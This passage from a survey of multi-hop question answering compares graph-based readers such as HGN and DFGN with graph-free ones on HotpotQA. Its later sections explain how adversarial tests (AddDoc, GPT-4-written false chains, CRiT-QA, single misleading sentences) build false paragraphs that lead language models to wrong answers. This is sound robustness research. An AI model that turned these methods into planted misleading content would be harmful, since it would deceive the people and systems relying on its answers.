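A third of the errors fall into the first and last categories, where HGN's answer may be acceptable and a better graph would not fix the error. The same is true of some errors in other categories, such as the "Ghanaian" answer, classed as a failure of common sense, and "Honeysuckles" for "Honeysuckle", classed as a failure of comparison.

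Only 16 errors are failures to combine facts, with a margin of about seven either way. That could mean HGN is good at multi-hop reasoning, or that few HotpotQA questions require it. Looking only at wrong answers can't settle this, because answers reached by a shortcut are usually correct and so are left out of the sample.

### Updating the graph level by level

He and colleagues tried to make better use of the hierarchy. Their method, GATH (Graph Attention with Hierarchies), updates one level of nodes at a time, so later levels receive updated vectors. If paragraphs are updated before sentences, information from the film's director sentence can follow the two-edge route to Trigiani's paragraph and then to the sentence about Greenwich Village. They also added edges from the question to every sentence.

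They first had to retrain HGN, and despite using the original code they reached a joint F1 of only about 70 on the development set instead of the reported 74. They tried both the published settings and those supplied with the code, and Fang and colleagues could not help them find the cause. The released model still gives the higher score, so the difficulty lies in training a new one. He and colleagues therefore compared GATH with their own retrained HGN:

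| Version | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGN, retrained | 78.3 | 87.4 | 70.3 |
| Two layers of graph attention | 78.0 | 87.7 | 70.0 |
| Question–sentence edges added | 79.1 | 87.0 | 70.7 |
| GATH: paragraphs, sentences, entities | 80.1 | 80.1 | 66.5 |
| GATH: entities, sentences, paragraphs | 80.3 | 74.4 | 61.2 |
| GATH: sentences, paragraphs, entities | 80.7 | 74.6 | 61.5 |
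| GATH: sentences, entities, paragraphs | 80.6 | 86.3 | 71.5 |
| Last order with question–sentence edges | 80.7 | 87.0 | 71.9 |

The best order adds 1.2 points, and the combined version adds 1.6. The combined version still scores about 2.5 points below the result Fang and colleagues reported, so the unexplained loss from retraining is larger than GATH's gain.

A second ordinary layer also lets information travel two edges, and it didn't help, so longer routes don't seem to explain the improvement. Going from paragraphs to sentences to entities lowered joint F1 by almost four points, even though Fang and colleagues thought a reader should work in that order.

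The results for the two orders that start with sentences are particularly hard to explain. In both, the sentence nodes receive messages only once, from the same starting vectors, and HGN predicts supporting facts from those nodes. Yet supporting-fact F1 is 86.3 with one order and 74.6 with the other. The difference must arise during training, since the same information reaches the sentence nodes in both. The weaker version has a precision of 70.3 and a recall of 90.0, so it returned too many sentences, and a stricter cut-off might have recovered some of the loss.

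All four orders raise answer F1, by 1.8 to 2.4 points. This is the most consistent sign that GATH helps, although GATH also has more parameters because it uses separate weights for each level. The combined version gains least in joint EM on bridge questions, where following a route should matter most. It gains 0.98 points there, compared with 1.85 on comparison questions that ask for a name or phrase and 2.62 (about 12 questions) on those with yes-or-no answers.

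## What happens to accuracy when the graph is removed

In the most direct test of a graph's value, Shao and colleagues rebuilt DFGN with a stronger encoder, then removed the graph and retrained the rest of the model. The score hardly changed when the encoder was fine-tuned, but it fell by four points when the encoder was frozen.

### DFGN with and without its graph

The rebuilt DFGN uses two RoBERTa-large models. One scores each paragraph and keeps at most three that score above 0.1. The other encodes the question and those paragraphs as one sequence. The graph connects names in the same sentence and repeated occurrences of the same name, but omits the original's edges from title names. This version reached a joint F1 of 72.73 on the test set, 13 points above the original.

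For the version without a graph, Shao and colleagues removed the whole fusion block: the mask, the graph attention, the question update and the route back to the text. The encoder's output went straight to the prediction layers. They ran this comparison under both training methods and measured the results on the development set:

| Encoder | Graph block | Joint EM | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Kept | 45.91 | 73.93 |
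| Fine-tuned | Removed | 45.98 | 73.78 |
| Frozen | Kept | 36.45 | 63.75 |
| Frozen | Removed | 32.26 | 59.76 |

With fine-tuning, the graph block raises joint F1 by 0.15 points and lowers joint EM by about five questions out of 7,405. With only one figure per version, a real effect of a few tenths of a point is still possible, but a four-point effect is very unlikely. The result also isn't limited to one implementation, since HGN's developers found that fine-tuned DFGN scored slightly below plain BERT-base.

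The results probably differ because a fine-tuned RoBERTa can learn the connections between passages itself. When RoBERTa is frozen, only the new layers can learn them, and deleting the graph fusion block removes many of those layers. Fine-tuning raises the score by 14.0 points without the block and by 10.2 points with it. Too little training probably didn't cause the frozen versions' lower scores, because they trained for 30 epochs and the fine-tuned versions for only three.

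### Graph attention as restricted self-attention

Shao and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why an encoder might not need the graph. An adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges: $A_{ij}$ is 1 if node $i$ can receive a message from node $j$ and 0 if it can't. With $n$ nodes and scores $s_{ij}$, the weights in graph attention are:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}A_{ik}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

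In a fully connected graph, every entry of $A$ is 1, so the matrix drops out:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(s_{ik})}$$

Connecting every pair of nodes gives self-attention over those nodes. In the earlier example with Kasper, Peter and IFFHS, this would change the IFFHS node's vector after round one from (0, 0.50) to (0.58, 0.21).

The edges are therefore prior knowledge about which names are worth comparing. Self-attention can in principle learn to give the other pairs weights close to zero, though it needs enough training data to do so. The equivalence is looser for a Transformer such as RoBERTa, which computes its scores differently, as a product of two transformed vectors:

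$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W_Qh_i)^{\top}(W_Kh_j)}{\sqrt d}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the transformed vectors.

### Replacing the graph in a frozen system

If the argument is right, other layers should be able to do the graph's work when the encoder is frozen. Shao and colleagues tried several:

| Added between the frozen encoder and the predictors | Joint EM | Joint F1 |
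|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.26 | 59.76 |
| Self-attention among entities | 35.41 | 61.77 |
| Graph attention among entities | 35.79 | 61.91 |
| Full graph block | 36.45 | 63.75 |
| Two-layer Transformer over all the words | 36.23 | 63.82 |

The Transformer matches the full graph block without an entity recogniser or edge rules. The frozen system evidently needed trainable layers that mix information across the text, and a graph was only one way to supply them. Most of the four-point loss therefore probably comes from removing those layers rather than the edges.

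The rows for self-attention and graph attention isolate the edges, since both use entity nodes and the same scoring formula. Restricting attention to neighbours is worth 0.14 points of joint F1. Shao and colleagues concluded that self-attention can learn to ignore irrelevant entities, but their formula allows this only in a limited sense. The score can be written as:

$$s_{ij}=\text{LeakyReLU}(p_i+q_j)$$

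where $p_i$ depends only on the receiving node and $q_j$ only on the sending node. LeakyReLU always increases with its input, so every node ranks the others by $q_j$, in the same order. Such a layer can't make each son attend most to his own father. It can only pick out names that matter to the question as a whole. The test therefore doesn't show self-attention rediscovering the edges. It suggests, more damagingly for entity graphs, that this reader hardly needed them.

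The density of the graphs is unlikely to explain why the two kinds of attention scored about the same. On average, 28.8% of the entries in the adjacency matrix were 1, which Shao and colleagues considered relatively dense, and a dense graph would restrict attention very little. The original DFGN averaged 3.52 edges per node, which is sparse for a graph of 40 names but not for one of a dozen. But in Shao and colleagues' breakdown by density, the scores were still about the same in the sparsest fifth of the graphs, where at most 18.7% of the entries were 1.

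### Links between names inside the encoder

To see whether RoBERTa already relates names to one another, Shao and colleagues looked at its attention heads, the parallel sets of attention weights within each layer. They picked out the head that put the most weight on names compared with other words, and described four patterns:

- Names attend to related names. "Czech" and "American physicist" attend to "Emil Wolf".
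- Descriptions attend to the person described. "Filmmaker" and "teacher" attend to "Thom Andersen".
- A name in one sentence attends to the person whom a pronoun stands for. "Sri Lanka" attends to "Julian Bolling" in the previous sentence, although its own sentence says only "he".
- Names attend to the last token of their sentence, which the predictor uses to label supporting facts.

Only the first pattern has a counterpart in an entity graph. The examples show that RoBERTa can represent such links, but they all come from an attention head chosen because it represents these links, and nobody disabled that head to see whether the answers changed.

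*Concept-Grounded Attention* (Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades, 2026) added a learned bias to a pre-trained model's attention to make it favour words whose concepts are connected in a graph. On 200 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a later multi-hop dataset, the model gave relevant concepts 2.76 times as much attention as irrelevant ones, but the ratio was the same with the bias disabled. The bias also changed no answers. It was about ten thousand times smaller than the attention scores it was meant to adjust, and a stronger bias made the model's output worse.

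Duggal and colleagues also let the model attend directly to vectors for the concepts in the graph. This raised answer F1 from 18.8 to 22.1, but supplying concepts from unrelated questions raised it to 21.3. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from more trainable parameters. The scores are low and the system differs considerably from DFGN, so this isn't a replication. Still, few of the earlier graph papers included such a control.

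### Why HGN still gained from its graph

HGN's encoder was also fine-tuned, but Fang and colleagues still measured a gain of 3.35 points of joint F1 from the graph, or 1.99 in the first version of their paper. They mention the argument that graphs may be unnecessary and reply only that their own graph is different because it has several levels of nodes.

That difference explains much of the disagreement. DFGN's graph contains only names. In HGN, adding paragraph and sentence nodes raised supporting-fact F1 by 2.61 points and answer F1 by 1.10. Adding entity nodes then lowered supporting-fact F1 by 0.04 and raised answer F1 by 0.42. In both experiments, a graph of names did little for a fine-tuned encoder. Neither experiment shows whether sentence nodes help because of their edges or because each sentence gets its own vector.

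Wu and colleagues provide some evidence from S2G, their graph-free reader. S2G puts a marker token before each sentence, and the encoder turns it into a vector for that sentence. When they added a simplified version of HGN's graph, with sentence and entity nodes, answer EM fell from 65.1 to 64.7 and joint EM from 44.5 to 44.0. Drops this small could be chance, and the graph had no paragraph nodes, but adding it did not improve a reader that already had sentence vectors.

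S2G is not entirely graph-free, despite its name. Each marker can exchange information only with the words of its own sentence and with the other markers. By the algebra above, this restriction is an adjacency matrix whose nodes are words and sentences. But the restriction needs no entity recogniser or hyperlinks, and removing it lowered joint EM by only 0.2 points.

HGN's additional training targets are a less likely explanation, since dropping the ones for paragraphs and the answer entity lowered the first version's score by only 0.3 points. Training on supporting facts seems to matter more, with or without a graph. When Wu and colleagues trained S2G on answers alone, its answer EM fell from 65.1 to 64.1.

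HGN's weak graph-free baseline may explain the rest of the graph's apparent gain. That baseline scored nearly three points below the graph-free reader of Shao and colleagues, which uses the same type of encoder. The full HGN model beats that reader by only 0.59 points. The two teams selected paragraphs and trained their models differently, so the 0.59-point gap doesn't isolate the graph's effect either. But a graph-free reader trained differently recovers most of the three points, so it is hard to argue that the graph is worth that much.

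This evidence doesn't show whether removing the graph would lower the accuracy of KGNN or CogQA. KGNN's encoder has no pre-training and reads each paragraph separately, so KGNN relies more on its graph than DFGN does. CogQA uses its growing graph to decide which articles to fetch, and a fine-tuned encoder can't relate a question to an article it hasn't received.

### Graph-free readers on the leaderboard

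Results on the blind test set show how far readers without a graph could go:

| Reader | Submitted | Graph | Answer F1 | Supporting-fact F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGN | December 2019 | Yes | 82.19 | 88.47 | 74.21 |
| Longformer | May 2020 | No | 81.25 | 88.34 | 73.16 |
| ETC | May 2020 | No | 81.18 | 89.09 | 73.62 |
| AMGN+ | January 2021 | Yes | 83.37 | 88.83 | 75.24 |
| S2G | February 2021 | No | 83.53 | 88.72 | 75.45 |
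| SAE+ | May 2021 | Probably | 83.61 | 88.95 | 75.72 |
| FE2H | January 2022 | No | 84.44 | 89.14 | 76.54 |
| Beam Retrieval | August 2023 | No | 85.04 | 90.09 | 77.54 |

(SAE+ has no linked paper, but its predecessor SAE used a graph of sentences.)

In HGN's results table, Longformer and ETC both trail HGN by about a point on answers, but ETC is 0.6 points ahead on supporting facts, where HGN's graph had helped most. Both models also use special tokens to represent sentences, which again suggests that sentence vectors matter more than edges.

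S2G's advantage came largely from choosing better paragraphs. Its selector takes the three most promising paragraphs, reads them together and keeps two. With ALBERT as the encoder for both systems, S2G reached a joint EM of 49.6 on the development set, compared with 47.0 for HGN. When Wu and colleagues gave S2G the paragraphs that SAE's selector chose, its score fell to 47.4, barely above HGN's.

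Later leading models went further in the same direction. *From Easy to Hard* (Li, Lei and Yang, 2022) cites the DFGN experiment as one reason its model, FE2H, doesn't use a graph. FE2H's selector chooses one paragraph, then reads it together with each remaining candidate to choose the second. For the *Big Stone Gap* question, the selector can use the fact that Adriana Trigiani directed the film when judging the paragraph about her. The reader trains first on SQuAD's single-passage questions and then on HotpotQA. *End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* extends the selection to any number of hops and keeps several partial chains of paragraphs, so one bad first choice doesn't ruin the search.

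These systems can use the first hop to inform the second through paragraph selection rather than a graph. High accuracy doesn't prove that they do, for the same reason it didn't for DFGN.

The leaderboard shows only that a reader can reach the top without a graph, not that graphs harm accuracy. Graph readers remained competitive until 2022, and the encoders differ from entry to entry. The choice of encoder can change the ranking: Li and colleagues' FE2H scored 74.90 with ELECTRA, below both AMGN+ and SAE+, and 76.54 with ALBERT, above both.

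### HotpotQA scores in 2025 and 2026

Beam Retrieval still led the distractor section of the HotpotQA leaderboard in a version with entries up to June 2024. PipNet was second with a joint F1 of 76.95, but it has no linked paper, so its design is unclear. Smoothing R3 and FE2H came next, and neither uses a graph.

Fine-tuned large language models have since scored higher. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2025), in *Bactrainus*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to select paragraphs, pick out supporting sentences and answer from those sentences alone. With a 70-billion-parameter reader, and again without a graph, the system reached an answer F1 of 89.01 and a joint F1 of 79.70, both within three points of the 2018 crowd workers' scores. Its supporting-fact F1 was 89.63, slightly below Beam Retrieval's. The Bactrainus figures are for the development set, which Barati and colleagues also used to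 compare configurations, so a blind test might give somewhat lower scores.

Better paragraph selection can improve answers only slightly. The Bactrainus selector has a paragraph F1 of 98.24, and giving the 70-billion-parameter reader the correct supporting sentences instead of the predicted ones raises answer F1 by one point, to 90.01. *AB-RAG* (2026), which introduces a retrieval method, describes it as easy to find the two relevant passages among ten and uses the distractor setting mainly to check its code.

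Model size alone doesn't produce these scores. Without fine-tuning, the same Llama model had an answer F1 of 80.04 when it received only the correct supporting sentences and 58.61 when it received all the paragraphs, about the same as the 2018 HotpotQA baseline. Part of the shortfall comes from wording, because F1 penalises correct answers that are longer than the reference. Irrelevant text also lowered the model's score by 21 points. These results are for a 2024 model and are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would score.

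Some recent work on HotpotQA still uses graphs. *HAGE* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that learns to move through a weighted graph. With GPT-4o-mini, the system scored an answer F1 of 67.8 in the distractor setting, the best of the five memory systems compared but below the original DFGN's 69.69. It scored 82.4 with a language-model grader, so the low F1 probably reflects differences in phrasing as well as wrong answers.

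## Adversarial documents that block the keyword shortcut

AddDoc, the adversarial test by Jiang and Bansal, should mislead systems that match keywords but not those that identify the bridge entity first. In published AddDoc results, DFGN, HGN and several large language models lose between zero and almost 20 points.

### Building a false paragraph

One HotpotQA question asks for the headquarters of the company where Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The article about Warrier names the company as Tata Consultancy Services, and the company's own article gives the answer, Mumbai. None of the irrelevant paragraphs contain the word "headquarter", so a program can find Mumbai by searching for that word.

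AddDoc blocks this shortcut in five steps:

1. Copy the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. Change the answer in the copy. AddDoc looks for a substitute among the ten words closest to the original in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors, and turns Mumbai into Delhi. If no word is suitable, it picks a random answer from another question. In a longer answer it changes one word, so "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
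3. Replace the bridge entity. The copy gets a random title from the dataset, here "Valencia Street Circuit", which also replaces the company's name in the text. If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting paragraph, AddDoc replaces that too.
4. Balance the titles by adding another paragraph that mentions the new title. Otherwise a model could learn to ignore any paragraph whose title appears nowhere else.
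5. Put the new paragraphs in place of irrelevant ones, so that the total stays at ten.

The third step keeps the true answer valid. If only the answer were changed, the text would place the headquarters of Warrier's employer in both Mumbai and Delhi. After the renaming, the company in Delhi is one that Warrier never worked for. A contradiction could still arise if some other name connected the copy to the article about Warrier, but Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found none. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, but even that would be too low to explain most of the losses they measured.

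Jiang and Bansal found such shortcuts in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled. To avoid them, they advised future question writers to keep the last step of a question vague. For example, "What government position" could match several people's articles, whereas "voted to be by the IFFHS in 1992" matches only one.

### How much accuracy the false paragraphs cost

Jiang and Bansal tested the HotpotQA baseline and their own two-hop model, each with and without training on supporting facts. The two-hop model compares the question with the text twice. A control unit selects which words of the question to focus on each time, so the model can search for "father of Kasper Schmeichel" first and the IFFHS vote second. They also trained the model's first step to predict the bridge entity.

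The main test adds four false copies for each supporting paragraph that contains the answer. The scores are EM, because a false answer such as "World's Best Defender" would earn partial credit under F1:

| Model | Regular training, original questions | Regular training, AddDoc | Adversarial training, original questions | Adversarial training, AddDoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 |
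| Baseline with supporting facts | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 |
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-hop model with supporting facts | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 |

The baseline with regular training loses 15.65 points under AddDoc, more than a third of its score. AddDoc leaves comparison questions unchanged, so the loss on bridge questions alone is almost 20 points.

Training on supporting facts reduces the baseline's drop to 9.12 points. Jiang and Bansal attribute this to the model having to find the evidence for the first hop as well as the answer. The two-hop model drops 12.97 points and scores only 0.71 points higher on the altered questions than the baseline with supporting facts. With regular training, then, two explicit hops made a model hardly more robust than a one-hop model that had learned to mark its evidence. Adding supporting facts to the two-hop model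 makes it worse. Jiang and Bansal suggest that the version without them can specialise in predicting answers, but it isn't clear why this would protect it from false ones.

The errors suggest that the false copies cause much of the damage. The baseline with supporting facts answered some questions correctly before the change and wrongly after it, and 96.3% of those wrong answers included text from a false copy. This figure slightly overstates how often the model chose the false answer, because the model predicts the start and end of an answer separately. Some answers began in one paragraph and ended several paragraphs later, so they could include text from a false copy by accident.

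Correct answers on the altered questions are weaker evidence of two-hop reasoning, because a single sentence can sometimes contain the whole answer. For example, one question asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and one sentence about *The Babadook* names both Kent and the producers. Adding a false copy cannot make that question require a second paragraph without contradicting the true answer.

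### Adversarial training and the bridge entity

For adversarial training, Jiang and Bansal altered the training questions in the same way and added 40% of the altered examples to the regular training data. All four models improved on the altered questions. The two that were also trained with supporting facts scored within half a point of their results on the original questions.

The models may have learned to handle this kind of false paragraph rather than to reason in two steps. When Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of false copies, scores fell by another 1.2 to 3.5 points. The false paragraphs may also contain new cues that a model could learn. The one in the example describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an information technology company in "Delhi, Maharashtra", although the circuit is a racetrack and Delhi is not in Maharashtra. A model could learn to distrust such mismatches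 without finding out where Warrier worked. Jiang and Bansal did find evidence against one possible cue, the unmatched titles, because models trained without title balancing did equally well on a test with it.

Removing parts of the two-hop model shows what its robustness depends on:

| Version, without supporting facts | Regular training, original questions | Regular training, AddDoc | Adversarial training, AddDoc |
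|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop model | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| No control unit | 46.12 | 32.46 | 40.32 |
| No training on the bridge entity | 43.31 | 31.80 | 37.37 |
| One-hop baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |

After adversarial training, the two-hop model has no advantage over the baseline unless it has also learned to predict the bridge entity. The control unit adds just 0.40 points. Evidently a second step in the architecture isn't enough, and the model must also learn what the first step should find. HotpotQA doesn't label the bridge entity, so Jiang and Bansal assumed it was whichever supporting paragraph's title also appears in the other supporting paragraph. DFGN's training is less specific, because the targets for its second mask include every neighbour of the names in the question.

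Jiang and Bansal used the same bridge-entity training in a later system without a graph, described in *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2019). A controller chooses a sequence of small modules for each question. For a bridge question, "Find" locates the bridge entity and "Relocate" uses its vector to search the text again. Under AddDoc, this system's EM fell 5.4 points, from 50.13 to 44.70, while the baseline with supporting facts lost 9.1 points.

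### DFGN with and without sub-questions

AddDoc does not remove the link that DFGN's entity graph should use. "Tata Consultancy Services" appears in both the article about Warrier and the true answer paragraph, so an edge joins the two mentions. The false copy does not contain the name. If DFGN's answers depended mainly on this kind of edge, the false copies should have little effect on them.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Ask to Understand*, tested DFGN with BERT-base. (They are a different team from the developers of FE2H.) They also tested a version that learns to write sub-questions while it learns to answer:

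| Version | Original EM | AddDoc EM | Original F1 | AddDoc F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 55.66 | 48.08 | 69.34 | 61.28 |
| DFGN with sub-question generation | 57.79 | 52.34 | 71.36 | 65.12 |

DFGN loses 7.58 EM points, or about 9.5 on bridge questions if the comparison questions are again unchanged. In one example, the question is who formed the South Korean boy group whose debut album was *2014 S/S*. The group is WINNER and the answer is YG Entertainment. The false copies describe groups called Juarez and Epic, formed by "YG Arthur" and "YG Republic". Li and colleagues report that the baselines chose these false answers, even though neither group made the album.

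DFGN still seems to do better than the HotpotQA baseline, leading the version with supporting facts by 12.5 points on the original questions and 14.1 under AddDoc. But the comparison is loose because the figures come from different papers. Jiang and Bansal made four test sets, with different numbers and positions of false copies, and Li and colleagues don't specify which one they used. DFGN's smaller loss could come from an easier test, or from the BERT encoder and paragraph selector that the baseline lacks, so it can't be credited to the graph.

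Li and colleagues automatically split HotpotQA questions into sub-questions for training. One question asks for the founding date of the university where Kristine Moore Gebbie is a professor. The first sub-question asks which university that is. A single-hop model answers "Flinders University", and this answer is used in the second sub-question, which asks when Flinders University was founded. A GPT-2 decoder then learns to generate both sub-questions from the output of DFGN's encoder. DFGN doesn't use the generated text to answer the main question, so any benefit must come from changes to the shared encoder. Because the second sub-question names the bridge entity, this is an indirect form of the training that helped Jiang and Bansal's model.

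The remedy reduces the EM loss from 7.58 points to 5.45. EM also improves on the original questions, but only on bridge questions, where it rises from 53.38 to 56.24. On comparison questions, EM falls slightly, from 63.75 to 63.08.

Some of this improvement may come from training the encoder rather than from the sub-questions themselves. Generating sub-questions requires training the shared encoder, which the original DFGN kept frozen. Li and colleagues don't say whether they froze it in their plain DFGN, but that model scores almost the same as the original. Their joint F1 rises by 2.7 points with sub-question generation, and Fang and colleagues had already gained about 3 points just by fine-tuning DFGN's encoder. A fine-tuned DFGN without sub-questions would have been a better control.

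Li and colleagues also tested whether the sub-questions help people follow the reasoning. Sixteen volunteers tried to pick the correct reasoning chain from four options for each of eight questions. Those who saw the generated sub-questions were right 86% of the time and took 543 seconds on average, compared with 66% and 981 seconds for those who saw the supporting facts. The sub-questions are evidently easier to use, partly because the second one can name the bridge entity. This doesn't show that DFGN followed the same steps to reach its answer.

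### HGN loses little and SAE loses a lot

*Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reports HGN's result and compares it with those of SAE, which builds a graph of sentences, and the paper's own reader, which has no graph. This reader processes each paragraph separately with RoBERTa-large, so on its own it can't connect two paragraphs. In the full system, a second model splits the question into sub-questions, a third answers them, and the reader receives the question along with the sentences containing those answers.

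The table gives F1 on the development set. For the last column, a search program replaced the irrelevant paragraphs with other irrelevant ones, and no one wrote false answers.

| System | Original | AddDoc | New irrelevant paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 80.2 | 61.1 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, separate paragraphs | 77.0 | 65.2 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa with sub-questions and their answers | 80.1 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
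| HGN | 82.2 | 78.9 | 76.1 |

HGN loses 3.3 points under AddDoc and SAE loses 19.1, so a graph alone doesn't make a system robust. Perez and colleagues describe HGN's two altered scores as approximate because of mismatched versions of Wikipedia. F1 also understates the damage when a false answer shares words with the true one. But neither problem is likely to explain a difference of nearly 16 points.

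HGN's use of hyperlinks to select paragraphs may explain its small loss. The article about Warrier can link to Tata Consultancy Services, but it is unlikely to link to a racetrack in Valencia. The false copy could still be selected as one of the two extra paragraphs that HGN chooses by ranking, but the graph would then have a hyperlink edge to the true paragraph and none to the copy. Either the selection or the graph could therefore explain the small loss. Giving HGN's selected paragraphs to a reading model without a graph would help separate the two effects, but no such test under AddDoc seems to exist.

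Giving the reader without a graph the answers to the sub-questions cuts its loss under adversarial documents from 11.8 points to 3.9, about the same as HGN's. On the original questions, sub-questions without answers don't help, while the sentences containing the answers work equally well without the sub-questions. The reader benefits from being given the evidence for the first hop, and it doesn't need a graph to use that evidence. However, the plain version is a poor proxy for graph-free readers in general. Shao and colleagues' reader, which processes the selected paragraphs together, might have been more robust.

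The drop under AddDoc does not directly measure how often a system takes shortcuts. In the last column, SAE loses 17.6 points when the irrelevant paragraphs are simply swapped for others, almost as much as when some of them contain deliberately false answers. AddDoc changes the irrelevant paragraphs too. In the main test, four false copies and four paragraphs to balance their titles would be enough to replace all eight. Part of a system's loss may therefore come from unfamiliar irrelevant text rather than from following a keyword to the false answer. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, though, because AddDoc leaves comparison questions alone, and a new search may turn up some rival answers by chance.

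No published AddDoc results appear to exist for CogQA or KGNN. AddDoc alters the ten paragraphs of the distractor setting, which CogQA doesn't use. A version for CogQA would have to plant false articles in Wikipedia, and CogQA would then read one only if it was in the starting set or if another article led there. KGNN works in the distractor setting and would be easier to test. Its same-entity edges could connect Warrier's employer to the true paragraph and not to the copy, but DFGN has similar edges and still lost accuracy. (A later section covers attacks on DFGN and SAE that insert single sentences.)

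### Large language models and plausible false chains

AddDoc doesn't seem to lower the scores of large language models. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three on 2,000 altered questions. F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral-8x7B. The researchers concluded that these models rely on less obvious cues than word overlap. The models might also ignore the false paragraphs because the text makes little sense, or because they have already learned that Tata Consultancy Services is in Mumbai.

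Bhuiya and colleagues therefore wrote a harder test, in which the false paragraphs form a chain leading to a wrong answer. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. Changing "home" to "playoff" gives a similar question with a different answer. GPT-4 then generated one paragraph placing the playoff games at the "Maple Leaf Arena" and another giving that arena 4,500 seats. A model must distinguish home games from playoff games to avoid the false chain.

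| Model | Original F1 | F1 with false paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4, two false paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4, four false paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 |

(The GPT-4 rows come from a separate test of 250 questions.)

All the models lost accuracy. Longformer lost more when all the false paragraphs imitated only the second hop, as AddDoc's do, than when they covered both hops, while the language models did the opposite. This fits the idea that fine-tuned readers match words near the answer, while language models follow a chain and sometimes choose the wrong one. GPT-3.5 is a partial exception, since it lost slightly more when the paragraphs for the two hops came from unrelated chains.

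Some of the loss may come from questions that are hard for anyone. A team's playoff games can also be home games, so the example depends on a fine distinction. Bhuiya and colleagues found no contradictions in a sample of 100 examples with altered names, and discarded 13 of the 132 examples with other changes. But in their user study, five people answered only 70.6% of the questions correctly on average, even though they saw just the relevant lines. At least one of the five correctly answered 95.9% of the questions. Without a score for the same people on the unaltered questions, it is hard to tell how much the false chains confused them.

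Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, tested newer models and also dealt with memorised answers. They took questions from MuSiQue, replaced the facts along each chain with invented ones, and added false chains that branch off at each hop. The EM scores separate the two changes:

| Text supplied | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant paragraphs with the true facts | 34.96 | 59.08 |
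| The same paragraphs with invented facts | 24.77 | 50.86 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 19.30 | 47.74 |
| No text | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The invented facts lowered scores more than the false chains did, which reduced Gemini's score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 5.5. Part of the models' accuracy on ordinary questions may therefore come from memory, although rewriting the paragraphs could also have introduced errors. The false chains may not explain all of the smaller losses either, since Yun and colleagues didn't test the effect of adding the same amount of harmless text. The figures for Gemini are also inconsistent. The main results list its score on the full test as 44.27 instead of 47.74, which would increase its loss from the false chains to 6.6 points.

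*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) compares misleading text with harmless text. Its experiment placed extra documents between the two that a model needed, with the question and documents in different languages. Documents on a related topic lowered F1 more than irrelevant ones did, so the amount of extra text wasn't the only problem.

Documents that contradict the true answer pose a different problem, because careful reasoning over the text may no longer lead to a single answer. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports large losses for GPT-5.1 in this situation. In one setting, false facts from a knowledge graph did more than twice as much damage as false text. These losses differ from failures on a test like AddDoc, which is designed to keep the true answer valid.

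Models that reason at length before answering seem to cope much better with irrelevant text. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), such models did as well with long, noisy inputs as with only the relevant documents. The experiment tested whether they could find and combine the evidence, but not whether they could resist a false chain written to resemble that evidence.

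## Misleading sentences aimed at one reasoning step

DFGN lost about eight points under AddDoc, but about 30 under an attack that adds one false sentence to every paragraph. The sentence repeats most of the question, changes the relation in one hop and supplies a wrong answer. *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* introduced this attack in 2021, and Jiayu Ding, Wang and colleagues repeated it with new runs in *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Augmentation Training* (2023).

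In the main example, the question is which island lies 808 nautical miles northwest of the capital of Hawaii. One paragraph gives the capital as Honolulu, and another places Laysan 808 nautical miles northwest of Honolulu. The attack changes "northwest" to "southwest" and adds a sentence placing a different island ("Guangzhou Island" in the 2023 version) 808 nautical miles southwest of Hawaii's capital. The model then names that island instead of Laysan.

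A reader can reject this sentence without knowing that the capital is Honolulu, because the direction is wrong. Rejecting AddDoc's false paragraph about a company in Delhi, however, requires knowing which company Sachin Warrier worked for. The sentence attack therefore tests attention to wording at least as much as multi-hop reasoning, and a model misled by it may have failed at either.

### From a reasoning chain to a false sentence

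The method begins much as DFGN does. A BERT model selects relevant paragraphs, and software extracts names and simple triples such as (Honolulu, capital of, Hawaii). These form a graph, which the method searches for the shortest path from a name in the question to the answer. Ding and colleagues call this path the reasoning chain. Here it runs from Hawaii to Honolulu to Laysan.

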